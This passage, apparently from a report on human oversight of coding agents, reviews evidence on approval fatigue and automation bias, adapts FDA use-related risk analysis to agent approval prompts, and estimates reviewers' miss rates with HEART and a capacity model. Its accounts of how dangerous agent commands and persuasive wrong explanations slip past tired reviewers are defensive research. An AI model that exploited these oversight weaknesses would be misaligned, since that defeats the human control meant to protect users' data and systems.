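But users chose which mode to work in. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally will use manual approval where serious harm is most likely. That would make manual approval look worse even if it worked well. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, since the classifier lets agents run longer, which gives them more time to do harm in a single session.

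The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of each type, and 10 in each group cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though serious harm was equally common in both groups. The system might well flag the two types at different rates, for example because it flags sessions in which the classifier stopped the agent from doing something dangerous. Anthropic would need to publish the number of total and flagged sessions in each mode to rule this out.

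The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the classifier prevents more harm than manual approval. It is consistent with the tester study, but it does not establish that switching modes cuts serious harm by 60%.

### What people report about their own oversight

Logs don't record how tired an operator feels, so researchers also use surveys. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey that asked 1,488 US workers at large companies whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The rate was 18% in software development and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

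Overseeing AI seemed to be a particular strain on workers. According to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), those whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers who had experienced "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

The survey shows that a noticeable minority of workers blame AI for their fatigue. It is less useful for measuring how common the problem is, because someone who had one bad afternoon could truthfully answer yes. The question also combined using AI with overseeing it and asked respondents to identify the cause of their own fatigue. People in demanding jobs may have more AI to oversee and more reasons to be tired, so the differences between groups don't show that oversight caused the fatigue.

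A survey like this also can't show how many errors people miss, since they don't know about them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, demonstrated the problem with 36 programmers who worked with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

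The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. Time was an even clearer sign. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though fixing the defect probably accounts for part of that difference. A company surveying operators about their work would therefore learn more from "Did you check this one as carefully as usual?" than from "Are you confident that it is correct?"

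People admit to careless approval when researchers ask them directly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. So a company can't assume that developers who review code carefully also read the approval prompts.

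Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about past incidents will make them review actions more closely.

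### Checking AI output under time pressure

Experiments with professionals can show whether time pressure makes people accept wrong output from an AI system. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest were often far off. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

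The AI system reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), the participant started on the correct side of a clinically important threshold and moved to the wrong side, where the AI system's estimate also was.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but each average comes from only 19 widely varying cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that participants relied more on the AI system when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant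 increase.

The denominator of the 7% figure includes all the cases where the AI system was right or the participant had been wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases where a participant could have changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. On the other hand, people who estimate the same image twice sometimes change their minds anyway, and the study had no group that repeated the task unassisted. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

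A larger trial came closer to ordinary working conditions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 security analysts to groups and had each analyst review a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The analysts' pay depended on both speed and accuracy. One group of 56 could see an AI agent's verdict on each email and the reasons for it, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent. In each queue, Bono altered the verdict on one malicious email so that the agent appeared to have cleared it.

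Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the control group. But when the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts made the same mistake 54% of the time, not significantly more than the control group's 48%. When the agent correctly cleared a harmless email, analysts were right 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the control group.

Trusting the agent was partly reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and this was true of their queues. The false verdict may not explain the whole difference, because the order of the emails also differed. Analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had flagged, so the wrongly cleared one always came after at least five others, while the control group saw the emails in random order. Everyone worked under the same incentives, so the trial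 cannot show whether the rush made matters worse.

Microsoft, which employs Bono and sells the agent, concludes that analysts need not look at emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. Skipping these emails could be a sensible way to save time if the agent rarely clears a dangerous one. But the analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it cleared, and those would get through if nobody looked.

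The result also matters for approval prompts. If a prompt includes a message that the command passed an automated safety check, the operator may be less likely to notice when the check is wrong. A developer who wants operators to catch the check's errors should test the prompt with and without that message, using unsafe commands that the check passed.

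## Writing the use-related risk analysis

A use-related risk analysis is a table that matches tasks with errors, harms and controls. The FDA describes how to write one in three documents. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how to study users and their tasks. A draft, *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), explains each step of the analysis for drugs that come with a delivery device, such as an injector pen. A final guidance of May 2026 helps medical device makers decide how much of this work to send to the FDA when they apply to sell a device. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), two members of the FDA's human factors team, presented the table the FDA recommends in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*. The same steps apply to coding agents, although none of these documents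 covers them.

In August 2026 the FDA revised its 2016 guidance. According to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the process is largely unchanged, but the agency replaced its definition of abnormal use with one that closely follows IEC's. The FDA's older usage implied planning for every shortcut that operators take in good faith, and an AI developer can still do that.

### The operator, the setting and the equipment

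The analyst first describes who will use the product, where they will use it, and what they will see and touch. The FDA's list of relevant user characteristics includes eyesight, dexterity, experience and emotional state. Its list of settings includes rooms with several models of the same device, where a user may pick the wrong one.

Suppose an engineer supervises a coding agent that proposes 300 actions a day, 3 of them dangerous. On one day, the three might be a command that deletes a table from the live database, a setup script that sends passwords to an outside server, and a change to access rules that makes customer files public. The engineer approves or denies each action while writing other code. The engineer is also on call and can be paged at any moment about a fault in the live service. The agent can run up to four sessions at once, each in its own window. Every prompt shows the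 command, the agent's one-sentence explanation and two buttons.

Over a ten-hour day, an engineer gets one approval prompt every two minutes. An engineer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time, so experience gives them little reason to slow down.

An operator's condition changes during the day, even though eyesight and experience stay much the same, so the description should include the states in which people will do the work. "Tired" is too vague to design for or recreate in a test, but "the tenth hour of work", "four agents at once" and "a page interrupts the review" are specific enough.

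### Listing the tasks, including the invisible ones

The FDA illustrates task analysis with a blood glucose meter. The user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood and waits. The user then reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. An observer can watch the first four tasks but has to infer most of the last three. The FDA bases this analysis on a model in which a user perceives information, interprets it, makes a decision and acts, after which the device responds and the cycle starts again.

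Answering an approval prompt involves several tasks, even though it looks like one. The engineer has to notice which session sent the prompt, read the command and its target, work out what the command would do, decide whether that fits the job, and then click "approve" or "deny". Only the click appears in the log. A table that lists only the click will group several quite different errors in one row.

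Outside the prompt, the engineer also creates permission rules, checks finished work, stops an agent that is doing the wrong thing, and hands sessions over to a colleague. These tasks are easy to forget because the product never interrupts anyone to request them.

The FDA's 2024 draft also includes "knowledge tasks", in which users have to understand information that the maker provides. Watching people use the product usually won't show whether they understand this information, so testers ask them questions. For the coding agent, one question is whether denying a command also undoes the steps before it.

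The FDA recommends compiling the list by watching people use a similar product in their normal surroundings and asking them why they do what they do. For this engineer, some of that watching should take place late in the day and during an on-call week.

### Listing the errors

For each task, the analyst lists the errors that the maker could reasonably expect. The simplest is skipping the task, as when the engineer never checks which session a prompt came from. Other errors include misreading a command, misunderstanding it, or pressing the wrong button. The FDA's draft also covers foreseeable misuse and use by people the maker did not have in mind, such as a colleague who answers the engineer's prompts over lunch.

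Two established techniques help with this step. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from an action to the harm it could cause, while fault tree analysis works back from the harm to everything that must happen first. For customer records to be permanently lost, the agent must propose the deletion, its account must have permission to carry it out, the engineer must approve it, and there must be no usable backup. The company can prevent the loss by removing any one of these four conditions, only one of which involves the engineer's attention.

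The FDA recommends adding known problems with similar products to the analysis, using complaints, accident databases and the knowledge of trainers and sales staff. An AI developer can use published reports of damage caused by agents and its own logs. The analysis will still miss some errors. The FDA warns that use errors often surprise analysts and that testers need to observe people using the product to find the rest.

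### Tracing each error to a harm

The International Pharmaceutical Aerosol Consortium on Regulation & Science, an industry group, complained that FDA's 2024 draft guidance used "use error", "risk" and "hazard" interchangeably (Eglovitch, 2024, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA’s guidance on use-related risk analyses*). Keeping the terms apart is useful because each suggests a different remedy.

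A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the agent's permission to delete live data. The company can remove that permission. The use error occurs when the engineer approves a deletion on the live database, thinking it is the test database. A clearer prompt might prevent that mistake. A hazardous situation arises when people or property are exposed to the hazard, as they are here while an approved deletion is waiting to run. A ten-minute delay would give someone time to cancel the deletion. The harm is the permanent loss of customers' records, which a backup would prevent.

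The FDA also recommends considering what happens if the same error occurs repeatedly. An engineer who skips the agent's summary of its test results once probably does no damage. If the engineer skips it every evening for a month, faults can build up until nobody knows which change caused them.

### Marking the critical tasks

For medical devices, a critical task is one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), the draft of the 2026 guidance, defines serious harm as death or serious injury, which includes permanent impairment. For drugs with a delivery device, the FDA treats a task as critical if the same failures would or could cause any harm to the patient or user.

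The 2024 draft gives two examples for an injector pen. Releasing the button before ten seconds have passed is critical, because the patient gets too little of the drug, and even one low dose may worsen the symptoms. Failing to pull off the cap on the first try is not critical, because the drug isn't urgent and a short delay does no harm.

A software company needs its own definition of serious harm, and should write it before filling in the table so that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular row. For the coding agent, serious harm could mean permanent loss of customer data, exposure of passwords or personal information, or an outage of more than an hour. If the definition were "any harm", almost every row would be critical and the label wouldn't help set priorities.

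How often a task goes wrong does not affect whether it is critical. Only 3 of the engineer's 300 prompts are dangerous, but working out what a command will do is a critical task for all 300, because the engineer doesn't know in advance which 3 those are.

### Assigning controls and saying how to check them

The FDA follows ISO 14971 in ranking safe design as the preferred control, followed by protective measures in the product, and then warnings, instructions and training. It points out that instructions may not be available when a user needs them and that training depends on memory. Yet in the FDA's own example, the control listed for the injector's critical task is a step in the leaflet that tells patients to hold the button until it clicks.

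Each row also needs a check of whether the control works. Some checks need no test participants. To find out whether the agent's account can delete live data, someone can log in with that account and try it on a copy. A control that relies on people noticing something needs a test with people, and the test should measure what they do. Users may hear an alarm and still not act on it, as Strigini and Gadala point out. Similarly, an engineer might read out a red "LIVE" label correctly when asked and still approve the command beside it.

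The FDA's 2026 guidance helps device makers decide how much testing a product needs. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that the FDA added a step to its flowchart after the 2022 draft. If a device has critical tasks, the maker now considers the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing controls before deciding whether to submit test results. In Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a new touchscreen for programming an implanted drug pump needs new test data, but a new single-use blood lancet with critical tasks does not, because it is simple and similar products have been on sale for years.

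A coding agent is much more like the pump. The FDA's description of a complex interface includes devices that users program or monitor and systems with many steps. The short history of coding agents also already includes serious accidents.

### The completed table

The FDA's recommended table has no column for the operator's state. The version below adds one, which addresses a question in the 2016 guidance about what circumstances might cause errors on each task. It also combines a few of the FDA's columns to save space.

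| Task | Possible use error | State that makes it likelier | Hazardous situation and harm | Critical? | Control | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice which session is asking | Approves a restart in one session while thinking about another | Four agents at once | The live service restarts during a data transfer; long outage | Yes | Only one session at a time can reach live systems | Try to reach a live system from a second session |
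| Read the command's target | Approves a deletion on the live database, taking it for the test one | Tenth hour of work | The deletion runs; customers' records are lost for good | Yes | The agent's account cannot delete live data | Attempt the deletion with that account on a copy |
| Work out what a script will do | Approves a setup script after reading only half of it | A page interrupts the review | The script sends passwords to an outside server | Yes | Scripts run without real passwords or outside network access | Run a script that tries to send a dummy password |
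| Judge the agent's explanation | Accepts a confident but wrong reason for changing access rules | Tenth hour, after many correct explanations | Customer files become public | Yes | A separate program works out who would gain access and shows this first | Test engineers with harmful changes and persuasive explanations |
| Create a permission rule | Allows every command that begins with "git" | A deadline and many repeated prompts | A forced upload permanently erases the only copy of customers' files | Yes | Forced uploads always need separate approval | Create the rule and attempt a forced upload; test whether engineers refuse harmful ones |
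| Stop the agent | Closes the window, believing that this stops the agent | A page calls the engineer away | The agent keeps changing live settings; long outage | Yes | Closing the window pauses the agent | Close the window mid-task and see whether any action follows |
| Press the button | Denies a harmless command by mistake | Four agents at once | The agent waits; the engineer loses a few minutes | No | The engineer can reverse a denial | Watch whether engineers find and use this option |

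The pairing of operator states with errors is a judgement based on the evidence from hospitals and software teams. A rested operator supervising a single agent could also make any of these errors.

Some controls, such as an account that cannot delete live data, work even if the engineer approves everything. But separate approval for forced uploads fails if the engineer approves those too, and the display of who would gain access to the files helps only if the engineer looks at it. Both therefore need tests with people.

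Controls can also create new tasks. If the agent's account can't delete live data, an engineer will eventually have a good reason to delete some. The engineer may then ask a colleague to grant permission for an hour and forget to withdraw it. This task has its own use error, so it needs its own row.

### A badly written row

A hurried analyst might replace most of this table with a single row that lists the task as "supervise the agent", the use error as "user fails to pay attention", the harm as "data loss", and the control as "training and a reminder to stay alert".

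This row is hard to dispute but useless for design. "Supervise the agent" covers at least six tasks. "Fails to pay attention" is a guess about the cause of an error and doesn't describe what the engineer did. Two people watching a recording could easily disagree about whether the engineer was paying attention, so no test could show that the control had worked. The wording also makes the weak control look natural, since the obvious remedy for inattention is to tell people to pay attention.

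To correct the row, the analyst picks one task and describes an act that a log or an observer could confirm. The entry becomes "approves a deletion on the live database, mistaking it for the test database". The approval appears in the log, and the engineer can say afterwards which database they had in mind. The likely reason for the lapse, that the engineer was in the tenth hour of work, goes in the column for the operator's state. The harm becomes the permanent loss of customers' records. With a row this specific, the analyst will probably ask why the agent's account can delete live data at all.

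The same vague phrase could also mean reading only half a script or believing a wrong explanation. These errors need different controls, so each gets its own row.

### Whether to multiply severity by probability

Manufacturers traditionally scored each use error for likelihood and severity, then multiplied the two scores to get a "risk priority number". Strochlic and Wiklund, in *Medical Device Use Error* (2016), call this approach outdated. A manufacturer can flip a switch a million times to find out how often it fails, but it can't ask 10,000 people to program a drug pump and count the rare mistakes. Without such data, they argue, likelihood scores are "shots in the dark" that can differ between analysts by several orders of magnitude. They therefore recommend controlling any use error that could cause serious harm, however unlikely it seems.

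Multiplying severity by likelihood can mislead, as in the case of the coding agent. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 5. An analyst who thinks the engineer will almost never delete the live database gives that error 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, for a score of 5. Denying a harmless command gets 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood, which also makes 5, so the permanent loss of customers' records ranks equal to a few wasted minutes. If a colleague puts the likelihood of the deletion at 4, its score rises to 20, although neither analyst has any data.

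The FDA likewise considers severity "more meaningful" than probability for deciding which use errors need a remedy, because probability is hard to determine. But severity can be hard to judge too. Strochlic and Wiklund give the example of an accidental needle stick, which may cause brief pain or a fatal infection. Similarly, a deleted database table may take ten minutes to restore if the backup works, or ruin the company if it doesn't. An analyst who always assumes the worst will end up with a long list of critical tasks.

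*Making Way for Probability in Human Factors (Part I)* (Zampa, 2019) replied that something can be important even if it is hard to measure. Leaving probability out of the table also doesn't remove it from the process, because a test can reveal only errors common enough to occur during it. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, partly because a software study found that 15 people uncovered an average of 97% of the software's problems. Zampa calculates that this would require each problem to affect about 21% of users. By the same reasoning, an error that affects 1% of users has only a 14% chance of appearing in a test with 15 people. The company will probably not discover such an error before a customer encounters it, even if the error destroys the database.

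In *Probability in Human Factors*, the second part of the series, Zampa proposes selecting critical tasks by severity alone and using likelihood later, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The likelihood estimates would come from structured expert judgement, a method with fixed rules for questioning experts and weighting their answers by each expert's performance. The method estimated error rates accurately in Zampa's case study of a drug delivery device, but one case can't show that it would do so for other products.

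The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Strochlic and Wiklund accept that likelihood can help assess the risk that remains after controls. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, advises makers to control every error of moderate or high severity but still fill in the likelihood column. The FDA's position is slightly inconsistent. Its 2022 draft defined use-related risk as a combination of probability and severity, but the table that Fiala and Maiorana presented has a column for severity and none for probability.

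The case for estimating frequency is stronger for AI oversight than for medical devices. Six of the seven rows in the example are critical, so the company can't use severity alone to decide which to address first. It also needs to know whether the opportunity for an error arises three times a day or once a year. Frequency data are also easier to get. A company with 1,000 such engineers would record 300,000 decisions a day, about 3,000 of them on dangerous actions. The log won't show which 3,000, but the company can plant known dangerous actions and count how many the engineers stop.

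A sensible compromise is to use severity to decide which rows need a control, and frequency to decide which to fix first and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Keeping the two in separate columns, with frequency as a range, also shows readers which figure is a guess.

### What changes when the equipment is an AI system

The usability standards behind this method mostly predate medical AI. *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) is a guide to the risks missing from those standards. It identifies seven, according to TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026): misunderstood outputs, too much or too little trust, automation bias, loss of skill, stress caused by the technology, gradual drift into uses beyond the original purpose, and errors related to system changes or different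 operating modes. The researchers drew on standards, research and discussions with experts, and have yet to test their recommendations in pilot projects. The list can therefore help find missing rows, but it doesn't show how common each problem is.

Several of the seven have clear counterparts in the example. An engineer who hasn't written a database command for a year may no longer be able to judge one, so the description of the operator needs updating as well as that of the product. An engineer may think the agent is only planning when it is already making changes. A company that bought the agent to write code may let its support staff use it to edit customer accounts.

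An AI system's errors vary, which makes them harder to analyse. A drug pump with the same settings should behave the same way each time, whereas a coding agent may propose different commands for the same request. Nobody can list every bad command in advance, so it is more practical to write rows around effects, such as deleting data, sending it outside the company or changing who has access. The variation also makes it harder for the engineer to learn to recognise faults.

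The agent's explanations are another source of error. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians may trust AI output too much when it is polished and confident. In Microsoft's trial with security analysts, those who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed dangerous emails far more often than those who saw no verdict. An explanation is particularly unreliable when the agent has misunderstood the job, because the command and the explanation may rest on the same mistake, and the engineer may take their agreement as confirmation. The explanation is part of the interface, so the risk analyst should consider what happens when it is persuasive and wrong.

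A change to the model can also change the operator's task, even if the screen looks the same. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that detects lesions in the gut improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface, users and instructions unchanged. Fiala and Maiorana explain that the maker needs to submit only a short summary and a statement that the change does not affect human factors.

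That reasoning would be risky for a coding agent. Suppose an update cuts dangerous actions from three a day to one every two weeks. The agent is much safer, but the engineer now sees thousands of harmless prompts for every dangerous one and has even less reason to look closely. The remaining dangerous commands may also be subtler. The FDA's categories, however, determine only what a maker submits and do not exempt the maker from studying how people use the device. Maiorana also acknowledged that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface.

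The 2026 guidance's advice on changes that affect critical tasks is a better model for AI updates. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a maker that wants to rely on its existing controls without a new test should provide "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective". The FDA also recommends a second version of the table that compares the risks before and after a change.

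An AI developer could treat every model update as a change of this kind. Before release, the developer could give the old and new models the same jobs and compare how many prompts each produces, what kinds of dangerous action each proposes and how each explains them. If any of these has changed noticeably, the developer should revise the affected rows and repeat the checks for those rows.

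## Estimating how often a tired operator will miss a dangerous action

A use-related risk analysis needs a frequency for each use error, but a company designing a new product usually has no measurements of it. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and aviation industries have had the same problem for decades, and they use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to get a task wrong. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, gives two principles behind these methods. Any task has some chance of failure even under the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions raise that chance.

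### How HEART works

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is one of the simplest methods. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The analyst matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a base error rate, and then picks the conditions that apply from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of it applies in the case at hand. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, give the formula, which for two conditions is:

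error probability = base rate × [(*m*₁ − 1) × *p*₁ + 1] × [(*m*₂ − 1) × *p*₂ + 1]

Here *m* is the maximum multiplier for a condition and *p* is the proportion of it that applies, from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the condition is absent, which leaves the estimate unchanged, and *m* if the condition applies in full. Each further condition adds a bracket. If the result exceeds 1, the analyst has to treat it as 1, as Bell and Holroyd (2009) point out in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

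The base rates run from 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed, down to 0.00002. Three of the nine types could plausibly describe answering an approval prompt:

- a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill (0.16)
- a fairly simple task "performed rapidly or given scant attention" (0.09)
- a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill (0.02)

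Williams later helped check the multipliers against newer research. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell and Williams went through some 25,000 papers and abstracts, of which only 180 had usable error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. The table lists the conditions most relevant to approval prompts.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
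|---|---|
| Shortage of time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio, such as few dangerous commands among many harmless ones | 10 |
| A means of overriding information that is too easy to reach | 9 |
| No obvious way to reverse an unintended action | 8 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 |
| Distraction or interruption (added in 2016) | 4 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
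| Time of day, from the best hour (about 4 pm) to the worst (about 3 am) (added in 2016) | 2.4 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 originally; 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep since 2016 |

Tiredness has surprisingly little effect in this scheme. A lost night of sleep raises the error rate by at most a fifth, while a severe shortage of time raises it elevenfold. Bell and Williams estimate that distraction multiplies the error rate by two to four, which is consistent with the 2.8 that Westbrook and colleagues found for interrupted prescribing. But the evidence for the multipliers is weaker than a published table suggests. For example, two studies supported the original multiplier for unnecessary extra team members, and the review found only one more. Williams, who invented the method and co-funded the update, also had an interest in the outcome.

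### An estimate for one approval prompt

Suppose the on-call engineer from the risk analysis has been up all night with a fault in the live service. A dangerous command now appears in an approval prompt while the engineer is writing other code and has a deadline to meet. The analyst chooses the "scant attention" task type, with its base rate of 0.09, and three conditions:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion judged to apply | Resulting factor |
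|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lost sleep | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The estimate is 0.09 × 3.0 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 0.81, so the engineer would miss the dangerous command 81% of the time. The testers in Anthropic's controlled study missed 86%.

This agreement is almost no evidence that the method works, because anyone who knows the measured figure can choose proportions that come close to it. If the analyst had set the proportion for shortage of time at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the estimate would be 54%, and at 0.3 it would exceed 100%. Aghaei and colleagues complain that HEART gives analysts no concrete help in judging these proportions.

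The choice of task type changes the estimate even more. The routine, low-skill type would give 18%, and the complex type would give more than 100%. An optimistic company might choose a fourth type, for completely familiar tasks that highly motivated people perform with time to correct their errors. Its base rate is 0.0004, or one miss in 2,500, before any multipliers.

There is also a good argument that the calculation counts hurry twice. A task "performed rapidly or given scant attention" already includes some hurry, but the analyst also multiplied by three for shortage of time. Bell and Holroyd list this kind of double counting among HEART's weaknesses. Without the time factor, the estimate falls to 27%.

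HEART also has no condition for the last hundred prompts having been harmless, which is probably what matters most with approval prompts. The nearest condition is repetitive work with a low mental workload, which has a multiplier of 1.1 for the first half hour and 1.05 thereafter. The testers' miss rate rose by a similarly small factor of 1.14, from about 83% to about 95%, but this meant that their catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. When people already miss most dangerous commands, a small multiplier on misses can hide the loss of most of the remaining catches, so an analyst should also look at the catch rate.

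### How well analysts agree with each other and with the facts

The best-known test of HEART is Barry Kirwan's, which Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) describe in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*. Thirty experienced analysts estimated error rates for 30 tasks. Ten used HEART and the rest used two rival methods. Kirwan knew nearly all of the true rates from plant records and simulator studies, but the analysts did not. On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate, and the estimates of 23 analysts correlated significantly with the true rates. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors, reports that individual analysts got between 60% and 87% of their estimates within a factor of ten, and that the best HEART user got 77%.

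These results are respectable for ranking tasks whose error rates differ by factors of thousands, but much less useful for approval prompts. If the true miss rate is 86%, any estimate between 8.6% and 100% is within a factor of ten. HEART's base rate of 9%, which makes no allowance for hurry, distraction or lost sleep, would therefore count as accurate. But a company would design a very different product if it believed its operators missed 86% of dangerous commands rather than 9%.

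Kirwan's tasks also resembled maintenance work, and none required people to reason from their own knowledge, as an engineer must when working out what an unfamiliar script will do. HEART users were especially inconsistent about slips and rule violations, two of the most likely reasons for a careless approval.

The analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Boring and colleagues report only a 23% overlap between the estimates that analysts thought were accurate and those that were. An expert's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, which is a problem for Aghaei and colleagues' proposal to ask experts how confident they are in each proportion and weight their answers accordingly.

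A smaller study did support HEART outside the nuclear industry. Maguire used it to estimate error rates for aircrew tasks such as landing and hovering, and the estimates came within a factor of ten of rates calculated from US Army accident records. But Maguire had to adjust those records for errors that nobody reported, so the rates from the records were partly estimates too.

Studies of other methods show that estimates depend heavily on the analyst. In a European exercise that Boring and colleagues describe, 15 teams analysed tasks at a German nuclear plant. The organisers suspected that the teams disagreed because they were analysing different errors, so they narrowed the exercise in stages until every team had to quantify the same precisely defined failure. The teams' estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably, partly because teams using the same handbook looked up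 different tables.

Two later studies compared predictions with the performance of real crews in nuclear plant simulators. In the first, thirteen teams of analysts applied thirteen methods, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that, even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the rest differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 in the first set of scenarios and about 10 in the second. The teams had seen the results of the first set before they predicted the second, which may explain the smaller difference.

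The second study had nine teams and only four methods, not including HEART, so two or three teams used each method. Most estimates for the same task still differed by a factor of 10 to 30, and for the easiest task by about 1,000. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found several reasons why teams using the same method disagreed. They broke the task into different steps, allowed differently for the chance that a crew would correct its own mistake, and chose different factors to represent the same influence. Some teams reached similar numbers for different reasons. One might attribute most of the risk to a wrong diagnosis, and another to clumsy execution. For an approval prompt, these errors correspond to misunderstanding a command and pressing the wrong button, which need different controls.

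In both studies, the teams tended to underestimate the failure rate on the hardest tasks. The evidence is limited, because only 14 crews took part in the first study and four in the second, and the scenarios were unusually difficult. Still, a company has reason to distrust a low estimate of failure for a difficult decision.

People often defend these methods as a way to compare conditions, even if the absolute numbers are wrong. In the worked example, removing the time shortage cuts the estimate from 81% to 27%, while a full night's sleep cuts it only to 68%, so the company would deal with the deadline first. This is a reasonable use of HEART, but rankings can also be wrong. Boring and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people ran a simulated factory under twelve combinations of conditions. Judges ranked the combinations by how many errors they expected each to cause, and their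 ranking correlated only weakly with the results (0.38). The judges expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more. They had no expertise in such predictions and did not use HEART, so trained analysts might do better.

An AI developer can therefore use HEART before there is a product to test, as a prompt to think about operators' working conditions. Once operators are using even a prototype, measuring how often they catch dangerous actions is far more useful.

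### Turan's model of a reviewer with limited capacity

HEART estimates one decision at a time, so it cannot show how asking for one review affects the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June, models this directly. The chance *r* that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many actions the reviewer has already handled:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

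The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20% at 40 reviews beyond capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, and counted these as dangerous. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Every action that scored at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Moving the threshold changed the escalation rate, the share of actions sent for review.

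Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and treated letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times worse than a false alarm. On that assumption, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything for review. With the fatigue curve, the safest policy was to send less:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
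|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

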